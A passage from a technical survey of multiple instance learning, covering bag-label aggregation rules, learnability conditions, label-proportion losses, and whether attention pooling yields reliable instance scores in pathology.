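Sabato and Tishby say that their guarantees are for bags, and that learning accurate instance labels from bags is not possible in general. The harbour example shows how far accuracy on bags and accuracy on instances can differ. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of ten patches each, and half of them show a boat. Every photograph with a boat has one boat patch, four patches of harbour wall and five of water, while the others show only water. A rule that calls wall positive and everything else negative labels all 1,000 photographs correctly, but it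 misses all 500 boat patches, and all 2,000 patches it calls positive are negative. Its accuracy on patches is still 75%, because it labels the 7,500 water patches correctly.

This example cannot occur if members are independent, because some photographs would then have walls and no boats. Under independence, when a rule makes few instance errors, its error rate on bags is about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times its error rate on instances. At a 10% positive rate, the multiplier is 3.3 for bags of five, so a rule that mislabels 1% of such bags mislabels only about 0.3% of instances. The multiplier is 0.3 for bags of 50 and 0.003 for bags of 100, which makes accuracy on bags almost useless as a check on instance labels.

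### Results from 2024 to 2026

*Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (Jang and Kwon, 2024) proposes a PAC framework for checking whether a MIL algorithm can learn instance labels. *LadderMIL* (2025) applies one of the framework's necessary conditions to a new model. Under this condition, if an algorithm uses the rest of the bag to score an instance, any rule it can express that way must also be one it could express from the instance alone. The condition is not sufficient, so an algorithm that meets it may still get instance labels wrong.

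*Generalization and Learnability in Multiple Instance Regression* (Applebaum, Varadaraja and Giri, 2024) studies bags whose numerical label is the value of one unknown member. It proves the first bounds on how well a predictor trained on such bags performs on new data.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies PAC learning to programs that check written solutions step by step. A solution fails if any step fails, so the any-positive rule applies again. The number of training problems needed grows with the logarithm of the solutions' length, as in Sabato and Tishby's bound. For a finite set of N candidate verifiers that includes a correct one, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε problems are enough, or about 370 for a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. But each training problem comes with its correct solutions, so the learner can see which next steps are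 valid, which it could not learn from a verdict on a whole solution.

When the learner sees every member's label, even the logarithmic dependence on group size disappears. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, considers lists of instances with all their labels given, and counts a prediction as wrong if it gets any label wrong. Li proved that the number of lists needed is of the same order as the number of single labelled instances needed to learn the same rule, however long the lists are, even though longer lists offer more chances for an error. The same holds for written solutions that a fixed rule produces one token at a time, if the training data show every token.

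## Other rules for combining members into a group label

The any-positive rule suits molecules, but other groups get their labels in other ways. In *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions*, Foulds and Frank (2010) collected the rules that researchers had used in MIL and found that many papers do not state which rule they use. The rule affects how much a bag label reveals about the members.

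### Rules that require certain members

In 2003, Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer arranged four rules in order of generality. Foulds and Frank explain them with a locked door and bunches of keys, where a bunch is positive if it opens the door.

- **Any-positive:** The door has one lock, so one fitting key is enough.
- **Presence:** The door has several different locks, and the bunch needs a key for each. Photographs of beaches, with their sand and water, follow this rule.
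- **Threshold:** Some locks come in several copies, and each key works only once. Photographs of traffic jams follow this rule.
- **Count:** A stingy jailer also turns away anyone with too many keys of one type. A photograph of the open ocean follows this rule if it must contain water and no sand, because the upper limit for sand is zero.

Each rule includes the one before it as a special case. A count rule with no upper limits is a threshold rule, a threshold rule whose thresholds are all 1 is a presence rule, and a presence rule with one required kind is the any-positive rule. A variant from 2005 requires only some of the listed kinds, which would suit a robot that recognises a place after seeing enough of its landmarks.

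### Rules in which every member counts

Carbonneau and colleagues group the possibilities into two broad assumptions, the standard one (any-positive) and the *collective* one, in which all members contribute to the label. In the version that Foulds and Frank describe, the probability that a bag is positive is the average of its members' probabilities:

P(bag positive) = (p₁ + … + p_k)/k.

This holds exactly if someone picks one member at random and reports its label, as in a poll that asks one resident of each street. A weighted version lets some members count for more. If one positive member has a weight of 100 and five negative members have a weight of 1 each, the bag is positive with probability 100/105, or about 95%, which is close to the 100% under the any-positive rule.

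Under a majority rule, the label is the most common class in the bag, such as the winning party in a district. Labels can also be real numbers, usually sums or averages. Zankov, Polishchuk and colleagues (2025), in *milearn*, cut molecules into fragments and labelled each molecule with the sum of its fragments' values for logP, a measure of how much better a substance dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Their model's ranking of the fragments in a molecule by contribution had a correlation of 0.88 with the true ranking. In a similar test with averages of five handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.89. The sum rule held exactly for the molecules because the researchers computed the labels that way, but they acknowledge that a real molecule's logP also depends on how its fragments affect one another.

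### One bag under ten rules

Suppose an episode of a game has six moves, and each move picks up a key, a gem or nothing. The true sequence is key, gem, key, nothing, key, gem. Knowing only the number of moves leaves 3⁶ = 729 possible sequences. The table shows how many fit the bag label under each rule, where K, G and E are the numbers of keys, gems and empty moves.

| Rule | Formula | Label | Sequences that fit |
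|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the listed kinds | K ≥ 1 or G ≥ 1 | yes | 728 |
| Any-positive, for keys | K ≥ 1 | yes | 665 |
| Every move picks something up | E = 0 | no | 665 |
| Presence | K ≥ 1 and G ≥ 1 | yes | 602 |
| Threshold | K ≥ 2 and G ≥ 2 | yes | 260 |
| Count | 2 ≤ K ≤ 3 and 2 ≤ G ≤ 3 | yes | 230 |
| Majority | most common of the three | key | 193 |
| Proportion of keys | K/6 | 1/2 | 160 |
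| Total points | K + 2G | 7 | 126 |
| Full counts | K, G, E | 3, 2, 1 | 60 |

Any rule that ignores order leaves at least 60 sequences, because the same six results can occur in 60 different orders. Only other bags, or features of the moves, can narrow the choice further. Under the collective rule for keys, a positive label excludes the same 64 sequences as the any-positive rule, but it also makes sequences with many keys more likely than sequences with few.

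The figures depend on the label and the point values as well as the rule. If the episode had contained no keys, the any-positive label would have left only 64 sequences. If a gem were worth 7 points instead of 2, the total would be 17, which only three keys and two gems can produce, so the total would be as informative as the full counts.

### Every member correct, or at least one wrong

The second and third rows of the table have the same count because they are the same rule with different positives. Let cᵢ be 1 if member i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let eᵢ = 1 − cᵢ. A bag that is correct only when all its members are correct has the label c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k, and

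1 − c₁c₂…c_k = max(e₁, …, e_k).

The right-hand side is the any-positive rule with errors as the positives. Foulds and Frank warn that the rule changes meaning when the two labels are swapped, so anyone using it must be clear about which label is positive. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) shows both forms in a driving example. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go only if there is neither.

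The results for the any-positive rule therefore also hold for all-correct labels, with correct bags in place of negative ones. If each step of a solution has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 36% of 50-step solutions are correct, but only 1.8% of 200-step solutions are.

### Learning through a known rule

Suppose a network must learn to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with the sum of the two digits. Researchers in *neuro-symbolic* learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules, often train on labels like this. The network gives each image a probability for each digit, and the training program adds up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that produce the observed sum.

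For a sum of 2, the possible pairs are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). If the network gives the first image probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the digits 2, 1 and 0, and the second image 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the pairs have probabilities of 0.35, 0.06 and 0.02. These add up to 0.43, so the loss is −log 0.43. Reducing the loss mostly raises the probability of (2, 0), which already accounts for 81% of the total.

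Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) worked out when a classifier can learn instance labels from bag labels if the members of a bag are independent draws (*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*). Their condition, *M-unambiguity*, requires that two bags give different results if all the members of one share one label and all the members of the other share a different label. Sums meet the condition, since two 3s make 6 and two 4s make 8, and so do products and the any-positive and majority rules. The "exclusive or" rule, which indicates only whether two yes-or-no labels differ, fails because two 0s and two 1s give the same result. Under that rule, a classifier that swapped every 0 and 1 would match all the bag labels and get every instance wrong.

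The condition is enough because a classifier that misreads some instances will sometimes make the same mistake on every member of a bag. Suppose a fraction q of all instances are 3s that the classifier reads as 4s. In a fraction qᵏ of bags of size k, every member is one of these, so the predicted bag label is wrong. If 1% of bag predictions are wrong, q can be at most 10% for pairs and 32% for bags of four. This guarantee is weak, and the corresponding bound on the number of bags grows exponentially with bag size. The guarantee for sums is much stronger. Instance error shrinks in proportion to bag error because misreading a single digit always changes the sum, whereas it can leave a product unchanged, as in 0 × 1 = 0 × 2.

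The rule can also make some classes harder to learn than others. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2024), in *On Characterizing and Mitigating Imbalances in Multi-Instance Partial Label Learning*, labelled pairs of digits with the larger of the two. When all ten digits were equally common, zero was the hardest to learn. A pair is labelled 0 only if both digits are zero, which happens in 1 pair in 100, whereas 19 pairs in 100 are labelled 9. If the pair labels are equally common instead, zero becomes the easiest digit, because every pair labelled 0 consists of two zeros.

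Knowing the exact rule helps a lot. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained networks on weighted sums of digits. With known weights, the networks classified over 98% of single digits correctly, even when each sum combined ten digits. When the network also had to learn the weights, one of the best methods scored 97% with two digits per sum, 53% with three and 51% with four. Training the network first on 16 individually labelled digits raised the scores for three and four digits to 97% and 78%.

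### Right answers from wrong labels

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses *reasoning shortcuts*, errors in which a system makes accurate predictions from concepts that do not have their intended meaning. For example, a network that mistook every pedestrian for a red light and every red light for a pedestrian would still stop the car at the right times.

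He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that M-unambiguity assumes that a bag of identical labels is a valid input, which is often false in practice. They add that a flexible enough network could fit all the bag labels by giving images of the same digit different labels. They therefore assume that the network already groups images of the same digit together. The task is then learnable if exactly one way of assigning digits to the groups fits the bag labels.

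By this test, sums and products of digits are learnable, but the last digit of a sum is not. Adding 5 to every digit and dropping any tens leaves the label unchanged. For example, 3 + 4 = 7 and 8 + 9 = 17 both end in 7. No amount of data would resolve this ambiguity, but a second rule can. The remainders of a sum after division by 3 and by 4 are each ambiguous alone, but together they determine the sum up to a multiple of 12, which leaves only one assignment of digits. Remainders after division by 2 and by 3 determine the sum only up to a multiple of 6, so 0 could still be swapped with 6, 1 with 7, 2 with 8 and 3 with 9. He and Li trained networks on each pair of rules, and the results matched this analysis.

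Even an ordinary sum is ambiguous if too few combinations occur in the data. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) give an example with the digits 0 to 3, where the only pairs are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Both pairs add up to 3, and eight ways of assigning the four digits fit. Labelling a 0 directly leaves two of them, and labelling a 1 as well leaves only the correct one. They also proved that checking whether only one assignment fits is coNP-complete in general, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP.

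### Learning from majority labels

A majority label gives the most common class in a bag but not the size of its lead. *Learning from Majority Label* (Shiku, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) shows why the usual method, adding up a network's confidence in each class, can go wrong. Suppose two instances have confidences of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) for three classes. The sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the second class wins, although it is not the top class for either instance. The network can therefore match the bag label while mislabelling every instance.

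The Counting Network makes each instance's confidences almost all-or-nothing before adding them up. It uses a *temperature* of 0.1, which raises each confidence to the tenth power and rescales the results. The first instance's confidences become about 0.90, 0.10 and 0, so the sums are close to a count of predicted labels. The network then sharpens the counts in the same way to predict the majority class, so the loss is almost zero once the correct class is clearly ahead. Without this second sharpening, training would keep pushing the remaining members towards the majority class.

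Shiku and colleagues built bags from four sets of labelled images and varied the share of each bag that belonged to the majority class. The Counting Network labelled 74.1% of individual instances correctly when that share was between 60% and 100%, but only 44.6% when it was at most 40%. Averaging confidences got 68.7% and 22.8% right in the same two ranges. A larger majority leaves fewer possible combinations of member labels. In the game example, keys are the most common result in 193 sequences, but only 73 of those have four or more keys.

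The researchers used this finding to improve the method. They trained the network once, removed some of the instances it assigned to minority classes, choosing those least similar to the majority class, and trained again. Accuracy rose from 44.6% to 50.1% for small majorities and from 74.1% to 74.8% for large ones. In bags with a mixture of majority shares, removing every predicted minority instance was worse than removing none, because some of those instances belonged to the majority class.

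Bag accuracy is also a poor guide to instance accuracy when majorities are large. In that setting, one older method, which averages the members' features, predicted 99.8% of bags correctly but only 60.0% of instances.

### Which rule an episode score follows

Episode scores can follow any of these rules.

| Episode | Score | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arcade game | total points | sum |
| Long-jump competition | longest jump | maximum |
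| Search for a lost object | whether the agent ever found it | any-positive |
| Collecting a set of tools | whether the agent has all of them | presence |
| Best-of-seven match | who won more games | majority |
| Mathematical proof | whether the whole proof is valid | all-correct |

Return decomposition assumes that an episode's score is the sum of its step rewards, so it fits the arcade game. A sum can also reproduce the verdict on a proof by assigning the whole verdict to the last step, but this doesn't work if each step's score depends only on that step.

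Suppose every solution to a problem has three steps, and a model writes either a sound or a faulty version of each. It gets each of the first two steps right 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time, independently, so 16.2% of its solutions are correct. The learner has no labels showing which versions are sound. It gives each version a score, choosing the scores to minimize the squared error between their sum for a solution and the verdict, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, over unlimited data.

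Replacing a faulty step with a sound one changes the verdict only if the other two steps are also sound. The best-fitting scores for the sound and faulty versions of a step therefore differ by the probability that the other two are both sound. This difference is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the first step, 0.18 for the second and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the third. All three steps are equally necessary, but a sound third step raises the score more than four times as much as a sound first or second step.

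| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Verdict | Sum of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | sound | 1 | 0.85 |
| faulty | sound | sound | 0 | 0.67 |
| faulty | faulty | sound | 0 | 0.49 |
| sound | sound | faulty | 0 | 0.04 |

A verifier that accepted any solution with a sum above 0.5 would accept one with a faulty first step. A policy trained on these scores could learn a method that always gets the third step right but always gets the first one wrong. Its average score would then rise from 0.16 to 0.65, while its success rate would fall from 16.2% to zero.

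More data would not change these scores, but using the correct rule would, because a single correct solution then identifies the sound version of each step. A learner that works with probabilities can apply the same rule by multiplying them. If it already gives the three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 of being sound, it predicts a correct solution with probability 0.162. After a wrong solution, the probability of being faulty rises from 80% to 95% for the third step, but only from 10% to 12% for each of the other two.

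## Fitting group totals or fitting each member to the group average

When a bag's label is the average of its members' labels, a learner can train on it in two ways. It can compare the average of its predictions for the members with the bag's label, or compare each prediction with that label separately.

Write f(x) for the prediction for an instance, ȳ for the bag's average label and f̄ for the average prediction in the bag. With squared error, the *bag-level loss* of one bag is

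(ȳ − f̄)²

and the *instance-level loss* is

[(ȳ − f(x₁))² + … + (ȳ − f(x_k))²]/k.

Training minimises either the bag-level or the instance-level loss, averaged over all bags. When the labels are proportions, minimising the bag-level loss is called *proportion matching*. *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning* (2024) describes the instance-level loss as treating the bag's label as if it were every member's label.

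Bag 1 in the opening table contains A, C and D. Only A is positive, so the bag's label is 1/3. The table below gives both losses for four sets of predictions.

| Predictions for A, C, D | Bag-level loss | Variance within the bag | Instance-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0, 0, 1 (wrong member) | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.091 |

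The bag-level loss is zero in the first three rows, so other bags are needed to tell which of them is right. The instance-level loss is lowest when all three predictions are the same, and it is no lower for the correct labels than for the wrong ones. In the last row, the average prediction of 0.4 is slightly too high. A small training step on the bag-level loss would lower all three predictions equally. A step on the instance-level loss would lower the prediction for A and raise the other two, which moves every prediction away from its true label.

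### A penalty on differences within a bag

In each row, the instance-level loss is the sum of the two columns before it. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Aggregate responses*, proved that this always holds for squared error. The error on each member has two parts:

ȳ − f(xᵢ) = (ȳ − f̄) + (f̄ − f(xᵢ)).

Squaring this and averaging over the bag gives the square of the first part, the average square of the second, and a cross term. The cross term is zero because deviations from an average add up to zero. Therefore

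instance-level loss = bag-level loss + average of (f(xᵢ) − f̄)².

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the bag. It does not depend on the labels, so it penalises any difference between members' predictions, even when the members really differ. For other losses that are convex in the prediction, the instance-level loss is still at least as large as the bag-level loss. If the loss's curvature is bounded above, the gap is at most a multiple of the same variance.

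When bags are random, the penalty leads to the mixture that EasyLLP corrects for. If an instance is positive with probability η, and a share p of the population is positive, a flexible model trained on the instance-level loss with unlimited data predicts

η/k + (1 − 1/k)p.

With bags of 10 and p = 0.3, an instance with a true probability of 0.8 gets a prediction of 0.35, and one with a true probability of 0.1 gets 0.28. The predictions are in the right order, which may be enough for ranking, but a cut-off of 0.5 would label both instances negative.

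In linear regression with random bags of k instances, the same effect shrinks the learned weights to about 1/k of their true values. *PriorBoost* (Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni, 2024) proved that, however much data there is, the squared error in the weights is at least (1 − 1/k)² times the squared length of the true weights. This lower bound is 25% of the squared length for pairs and 64% for bags of five. The penalty does less harm when members of a bag have similar labels, which is why some methods group instances adaptively.

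### When the penalty helps

The penalty also makes the learned model less sensitive to noise. Javanmard, Chen and colleagues calculated both effects for a linear model with d independent, normally distributed features and n instances in random bags of k. Each response is the model's true output, which has variance 1, plus noise with variance σ². Write ψ for n/d, the number of instances per feature. For large n and d, the expected squared error in predicting the true output for a new instance is

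- bag-level loss: σ²/(ψ/k − 1)
- instance-level loss: (1 − 1/k)² + (1 − 1/k)/(k(ψ − 1)) + σ²/(k(ψ − 1))

The first formula applies only when there are more bags than features. The estimator it describes has no bias, so its error goes to zero as data accumulate. In the second formula, only the last term, which is small, depends on the noise. The table applies the formulas to 100 features and bags of five.

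| Instances | Bags | Noise variance σ² | Error, bag-level loss | Error, instance-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.65 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. In the second row, the bag-level fit has twice that error, so the instance-level loss does better mostly because it keeps predictions close to zero. It has the lower error when σ² is above about 0.67 with 1,000 instances, or above about 12.7 with 10,000.

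Larger bags make the bag-level fit noisier and the instance-level fit less noisy but more biased. With bags of nine instead of five, the 1,000 instances give only about 111 labels for 100 weights, and the error of the bag-level fit rises from σ² to 9σ². The noise term of the instance-level fit falls from σ²/45 to σ²/81, while its bias rises from 0.66 to 0.80.

### Choosing a mixture

Javanmard and colleagues therefore propose an *interpolating loss*, which adds the variance penalty to the bag-level loss with a weight ρ between 0 and 1. This gives the bag-level loss at ρ = 0 and the instance-level loss at ρ = 1. As ρ rises, bias grows and variance shrinks, so the best ρ is often between the two extremes. Their simulations with 100 features closely matched the theory.

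They also trained neural networks to predict house prices in the Boston area from 13 features, such as crime rates and the number of rooms. They tried bag sizes from 80 to 240 and trained 20 networks for each setting. The best ρ was 0 for bags of 80, 1 for bags of 240 and in between for intermediate sizes. The dataset covers only 506 neighbourhoods, so bags of 240 give at most two labels, and it is not surprising that nearly uniform predictions did best at that size.

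The researchers suggest choosing ρ by cross-validation, testing each value on held-out data. If those data also have only bag labels, the plain bag-level loss is a poor test because it does not count errors that cancel within a bag. For random bags, the centred loss of Busa-Fekete and colleagues would be a better test because it estimates the error on single instances.

The best bag size can also depend on the loss. To protect privacy, an organisation may add random noise to each bag's average before releasing it. Larger bags need less noise, because one person's response changes the average less. Javanmard and colleagues calculate that the prediction error caused by this noise is proportional to 1/(ψ − k) under the bag-level loss and 1/(k²(ψ − 1)) under the instance-level loss. With ten instances per feature, going from single instances to bags of five multiplies the error by 1.8 under the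 bag-level loss and divides it by 25 under the instance-level loss. When they chose the bag size (from 1 to 5) and ρ together, the best combination was bags of five with the full penalty. But they let the added noise grow with the size of the dataset until the bias no longer matters, which favours the instance-level loss.

### What has to be in a training batch

Neural networks usually train on small batches of instances. The bag-level loss needs the average prediction for a bag, so all its members must be in the same batch. The instance-level loss needs only a list of instances, each paired with its bag's average label, so the learner can shuffle the list, split it anywhere and discard the record of which instances belonged together. In *PriorBoost*, Javanmard and colleagues note that the instance-level loss suits large commercial systems that train continuously, since a separate system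 can do the grouping.

Linear models are an exception because their bag-level loss needs only each bag's average features. Using only these averages also hides individuals' features, which is not possible with the instance-level loss.

### Assigning labels during training

Proportion matching can go wrong in large neural networks. *Learning from Label Proportions via Proportional Value Classification* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can fit the proportions by giving every member of a bag the same prediction, as in the third row of the first table. Unlimited random bags would rule this out, but a network can memorise a limited number of bags.

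Their method avoids this by predicting the probability of each possible count instead of the average. If all three members have a probability of 1/3, the chance of exactly one positive is 4/9, but predictions of 1, 0 and 0 make it certain. The loss therefore favours definite predictions when the labels are definite, although 0, 0 and 1 would give the same loss on this bag.

A more common remedy is to keep proportion matching and add a second loss on labels that the program assigns to individual members, called *pseudo-labels*. In the method of Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, the assigned labels must match the bag's proportions exactly. Suppose one of three members is positive, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Rounding would make two of them positive. The possible assignments with one positive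 have probabilities of

- 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.288 if it is the first member
- 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.108 if it is the second
- 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.008 if it is the third

The program chooses the first assignment. With many classes and large bags there are too many assignments to list, so it finds the best one with a standard minimum-cost flow algorithm. It then trains only on assigned labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.6. In the example, it would use the labels of the first and third members and ignore the second member's label, "negative", which has a probability of 0.4.

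Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Forming Auxiliary High-confident Instance-level Loss to Promote Learning from Label Proportions*, found that labels assigned to individual members become less accurate as bags grow. Their method, L²P-AHIL, gives each member its most probable class and then weights that label by two measures of confidence. The first is how strongly the network favours a single class for that member. The second is whether the predictions for a class are concentrated on the right number of members. For example, if a bag holds two dogs, most of the "dog" probability should fall on two images. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Label Proportions Learning*, also separate assigned labels by confidence to limit noise from wrong labels.

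The table shows the dual-proportion paper's accuracy results on individual test images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and MiniImageNet also has 100 classes. ROT is an older method that assigns fractional labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, bags of 128 | CIFAR-100, bags of 16 | CIFAR-100, bags of 128 | MiniImageNet, bags of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion matching only | 65.0% | 71.3% | 25.9% | 9.1% |
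| ROT | 92.2% | 72.7% | 11.0% | 3.5% |
| L²P-AHIL | 93.6% | 78.7% | 72.2% | 16.9% |
| Dual-proportion method | 94.5% | 80.3% | 73.3% | 19.0% |
| Every image labelled | 96.1% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |

The dual-proportion method beat L²P-AHIL in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and bag size. It took about 51 seconds per pass through CIFAR-100 with bags of 128, compared with 18 for proportion matching alone.

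Assigned labels probably account for only part of the improvement. The newer methods also train on heavily altered copies of each image, which proportion matching did not use in this comparison. On CIFAR-100 with bags of 16, the dual-proportion method scored slightly higher than training with every label, which suggests that other parts of the training helped too.

The same method's score also varies between papers. With random bags of 128 on CIFAR-10, ROT scored 92.2% in the table but 35.0% in the October 2026 comparison by Ma and colleagues that introduced moment matching. The count-based method led proportion matching by 76.0% to 49.2% in its own paper, but by 64.4% to 60.0% in the later comparison. Differences of a point or two between methods therefore mean little unless the training set-up is the same.

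Images usually have definite classes, but an advertising click may have only a 10% chance of leading to a purchase. If the model correctly predicts 10%, a threshold of 0.6 would exclude every assigned label of "purchase" and keep every label of "no purchase". The second loss would then push the prediction below 10%. Assigned labels also cannot resolve a lack of identifiability. In the earlier example of circles and squares, if the network starts by calling squares positive, the assigned labels will match every proportion and reinforce the mistake.

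### The same choice for episodes

For an episode with return R and predicted step rewards r̂₁, …, r̂_H, the bag-level loss compares the return with the sum:

(R − (r̂₁ + … + r̂_H))².

The instance-level loss gives every step the episode's score as its target. If the step rewards have to add up to the return, each step's target is instead an equal share of the return, R/H, which amounts to uniform redistribution.

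The four bags in the opening table, treated as episodes, have returns of 2, 4, 3 and −2. If each kind of step has one reward, the instance-level loss sets that reward to the step's average share of the return. The table compares these rewards with the true ones and with those from a mixture in which ρ is close to zero.

| Step | True reward | Instance-level loss | Bag-level loss with a tiny penalty |
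|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| B | 1 | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| C | 0 | 0.44 | −0.29 |
| D | −1 | 0.00 | −0.42 |
| E | −1 | 0.17 | −1.29 |

The instance-level loss gives B a higher value than A because B appears only in the two best episodes, while A also appears in a weaker one. In random bags, the effects of the other steps in the bag would average out, but in episodes the same steps may keep occurring together.

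Many sets of rewards fit the four returns, including some that make B look harmful, and the bag-level loss alone does not distinguish between them. Adding a tiny variance penalty selects the set that varies least within episodes, which in this case puts A and B in the right order. The penalty works because the true rewards are fairly even. If a single move decided a chess game, the same penalty would favour spreading the credit over moves that made no difference.

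## Whether models trained on group labels score members reliably

A network's structure, as well as its loss, affects how well it scores single members. This matters in pathology, where software cuts the scan of a tissue slide into patches, often thousands, and a MIL network learns from one diagnosis for the whole slide. Many networks also produce a heat map of the patches that most affected the prediction. A pathologist who reads the bright areas as tumour assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the values behind the map are instance labels.

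### From members to a bag prediction

A deep MIL network turns each instance i into a list of numbers, its features hᵢ. A classifier s turns features into a score, and *pooling* combines the k instances into one prediction for the bag. The table shows five kinds of pooling and, for each, the number that can serve as an instance score. The network computes the weights aᵢ from the features, and they add up to 1 in every bag.

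| Pooling | Bag prediction | Instance score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | largest of s(h₁), …, s(h_k) | s(hᵢ) |
| Average | average of s(h₁), …, s(h_k) | s(hᵢ) |
| Attention | s(a₁h₁ + … + a_kh_k) | aᵢ |
| Additive | s(a₁h₁) + … + s(a_kh_k) | s(aᵢhᵢ) |
| Conjunctive | a₁s(h₁) + … + a_ks(h_k) | s(hᵢ) |

Maximum pooling follows the any-positive rule, but *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that one wrongly scored member can determine the prediction for the whole bag. With average pooling, a few positives barely raise the bag's score when most members are negative. Perfect scores for a slide with ten tumour patches out of 1,000 would average only 0.01.

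Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, replaced these fixed rules with a weighted average of features. The weight of instance i is

aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + … + exp(u_k)), where uᵢ = w · tanh(Vhᵢ).

Training adjusts the entries of the matrix V and the vector w, and tanh maps each entry of its input to a value between −1 and 1. The second formula gives each instance a relevance score uᵢ, which the first formula converts to a positive weight. Ilse and colleagues wanted positive instances to get the high weights in a positive bag, but they described the weights only as a proxy for instance scores.

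An instance's weight depends on the rest of its bag. If four patches have relevance scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. If all four score 2, each weight is 0.25, the same as if all four scored 0. A patch from a slide full of tumour can therefore have the same weight as a patch from a healthy slide.

A high weight means only that a patch's features count heavily in the prediction, possibly as evidence of healthy tissue. Patches with low weights can still contribute substantially to the prediction because the network is non-linear, according to *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025).

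Once one positive instance has enough weight to determine the bag label, training does little to raise the weights of the other positive instances. Zankov and colleagues give an example with artificial proteins, using another kind of learned weight. Each instance was a pair of short segments, one from each of two proteins, and the key instances were pairs that contained two particular motifs. In a bag with two key instances, the network gave one a weight of 0.9966 and the other 0.0012, barely more than the 0.0008 it gave to two pairs that contained only one of the motifs.

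Researchers have nevertheless often treated attention weights as reliable estimates of instance labels, as *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) object in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* that attention-based explanations do not faithfully capture how a model reaches its decision.

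### A test with a planted shortcut

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built artificial datasets to expose networks that break the any-positive rule. In the simplest one, each instance has 16 random features. Most instances are background, with features scattered around zero. Positive bags also contain one to four positive instances, whose features are either more spread out or shifted upwards. Every negative training bag contains a marker, an instance whose features are all close to −10.

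Two rules fit these training bags perfectly: a bag is positive if it contains a positive instance, and a bag is positive if it contains no marker. In the test bags, Raff and Holt moved the markers from the negative bags to the positive ones. The correct labels stay the same, because a marker is a negative instance and cannot cancel a positive one. A network that learned the first rule will still be right, but one that learned the second will get every bag wrong.

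Raff and Holt measured success by *AUC*, the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Guessing gives 0.5. Two networks that pool instance scores, mi-Net and CausalMIL, had a test AUC of 1.000. Four popular networks went from 1.000 in training to 0.000 in the test: Ilse and colleagues' attention network, MI-Net (which pools features), TransMIL and GNN-MIL. They also count a network based on Hopfield layers as a failure, with a test AUC of 0.488, but its training AUC was only 0.495, so it had learned neither rule.

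mi-Net could not have learned the marker rule, because it takes the maximum of its instance scores, and adding an instance to a bag can never lower a maximum. With attention pooling, a marker can take weight away from the other instances and pull the average towards "negative". The four networks labelled every training bag correctly, but no heat map of a positive bag could have shown why, because the label depended on the marker being absent.

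Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. An older method, SIL, had a test AUC of 0.998 even though it ignores the any-positive rule by design. A network that passes may also fail under a different combination rule. On another of the datasets, where a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance, mi-Net had a test AUC of 0.000 and the attention network had 1.000.

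### Conditions for learning instances

Jang and Kwon looked for a theoretical explanation of such results. Let L* be the lowest expected loss that a model's class of rules can reach. For bags whose members may depend on one another, they require that

L*(bag) = α₁L*(1) + … + α_kL*(k),

where L*(i) is the lowest loss for instance i when the model uses only that instance's features, and the α's are weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In other words, the best way to label bags has to be a weighted combination of the best ways to label each instance separately.

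They find that conjunctive pooling always meets this requirement, and that pooling plain instance scores meets a similar one when the instances are independent. Attention and additive pooling do not, because they multiply an instance's features by a weight that depends on the whole bag. Jia and colleagues cite this result to support the softmax-weighted pooling they use for reasoning steps.

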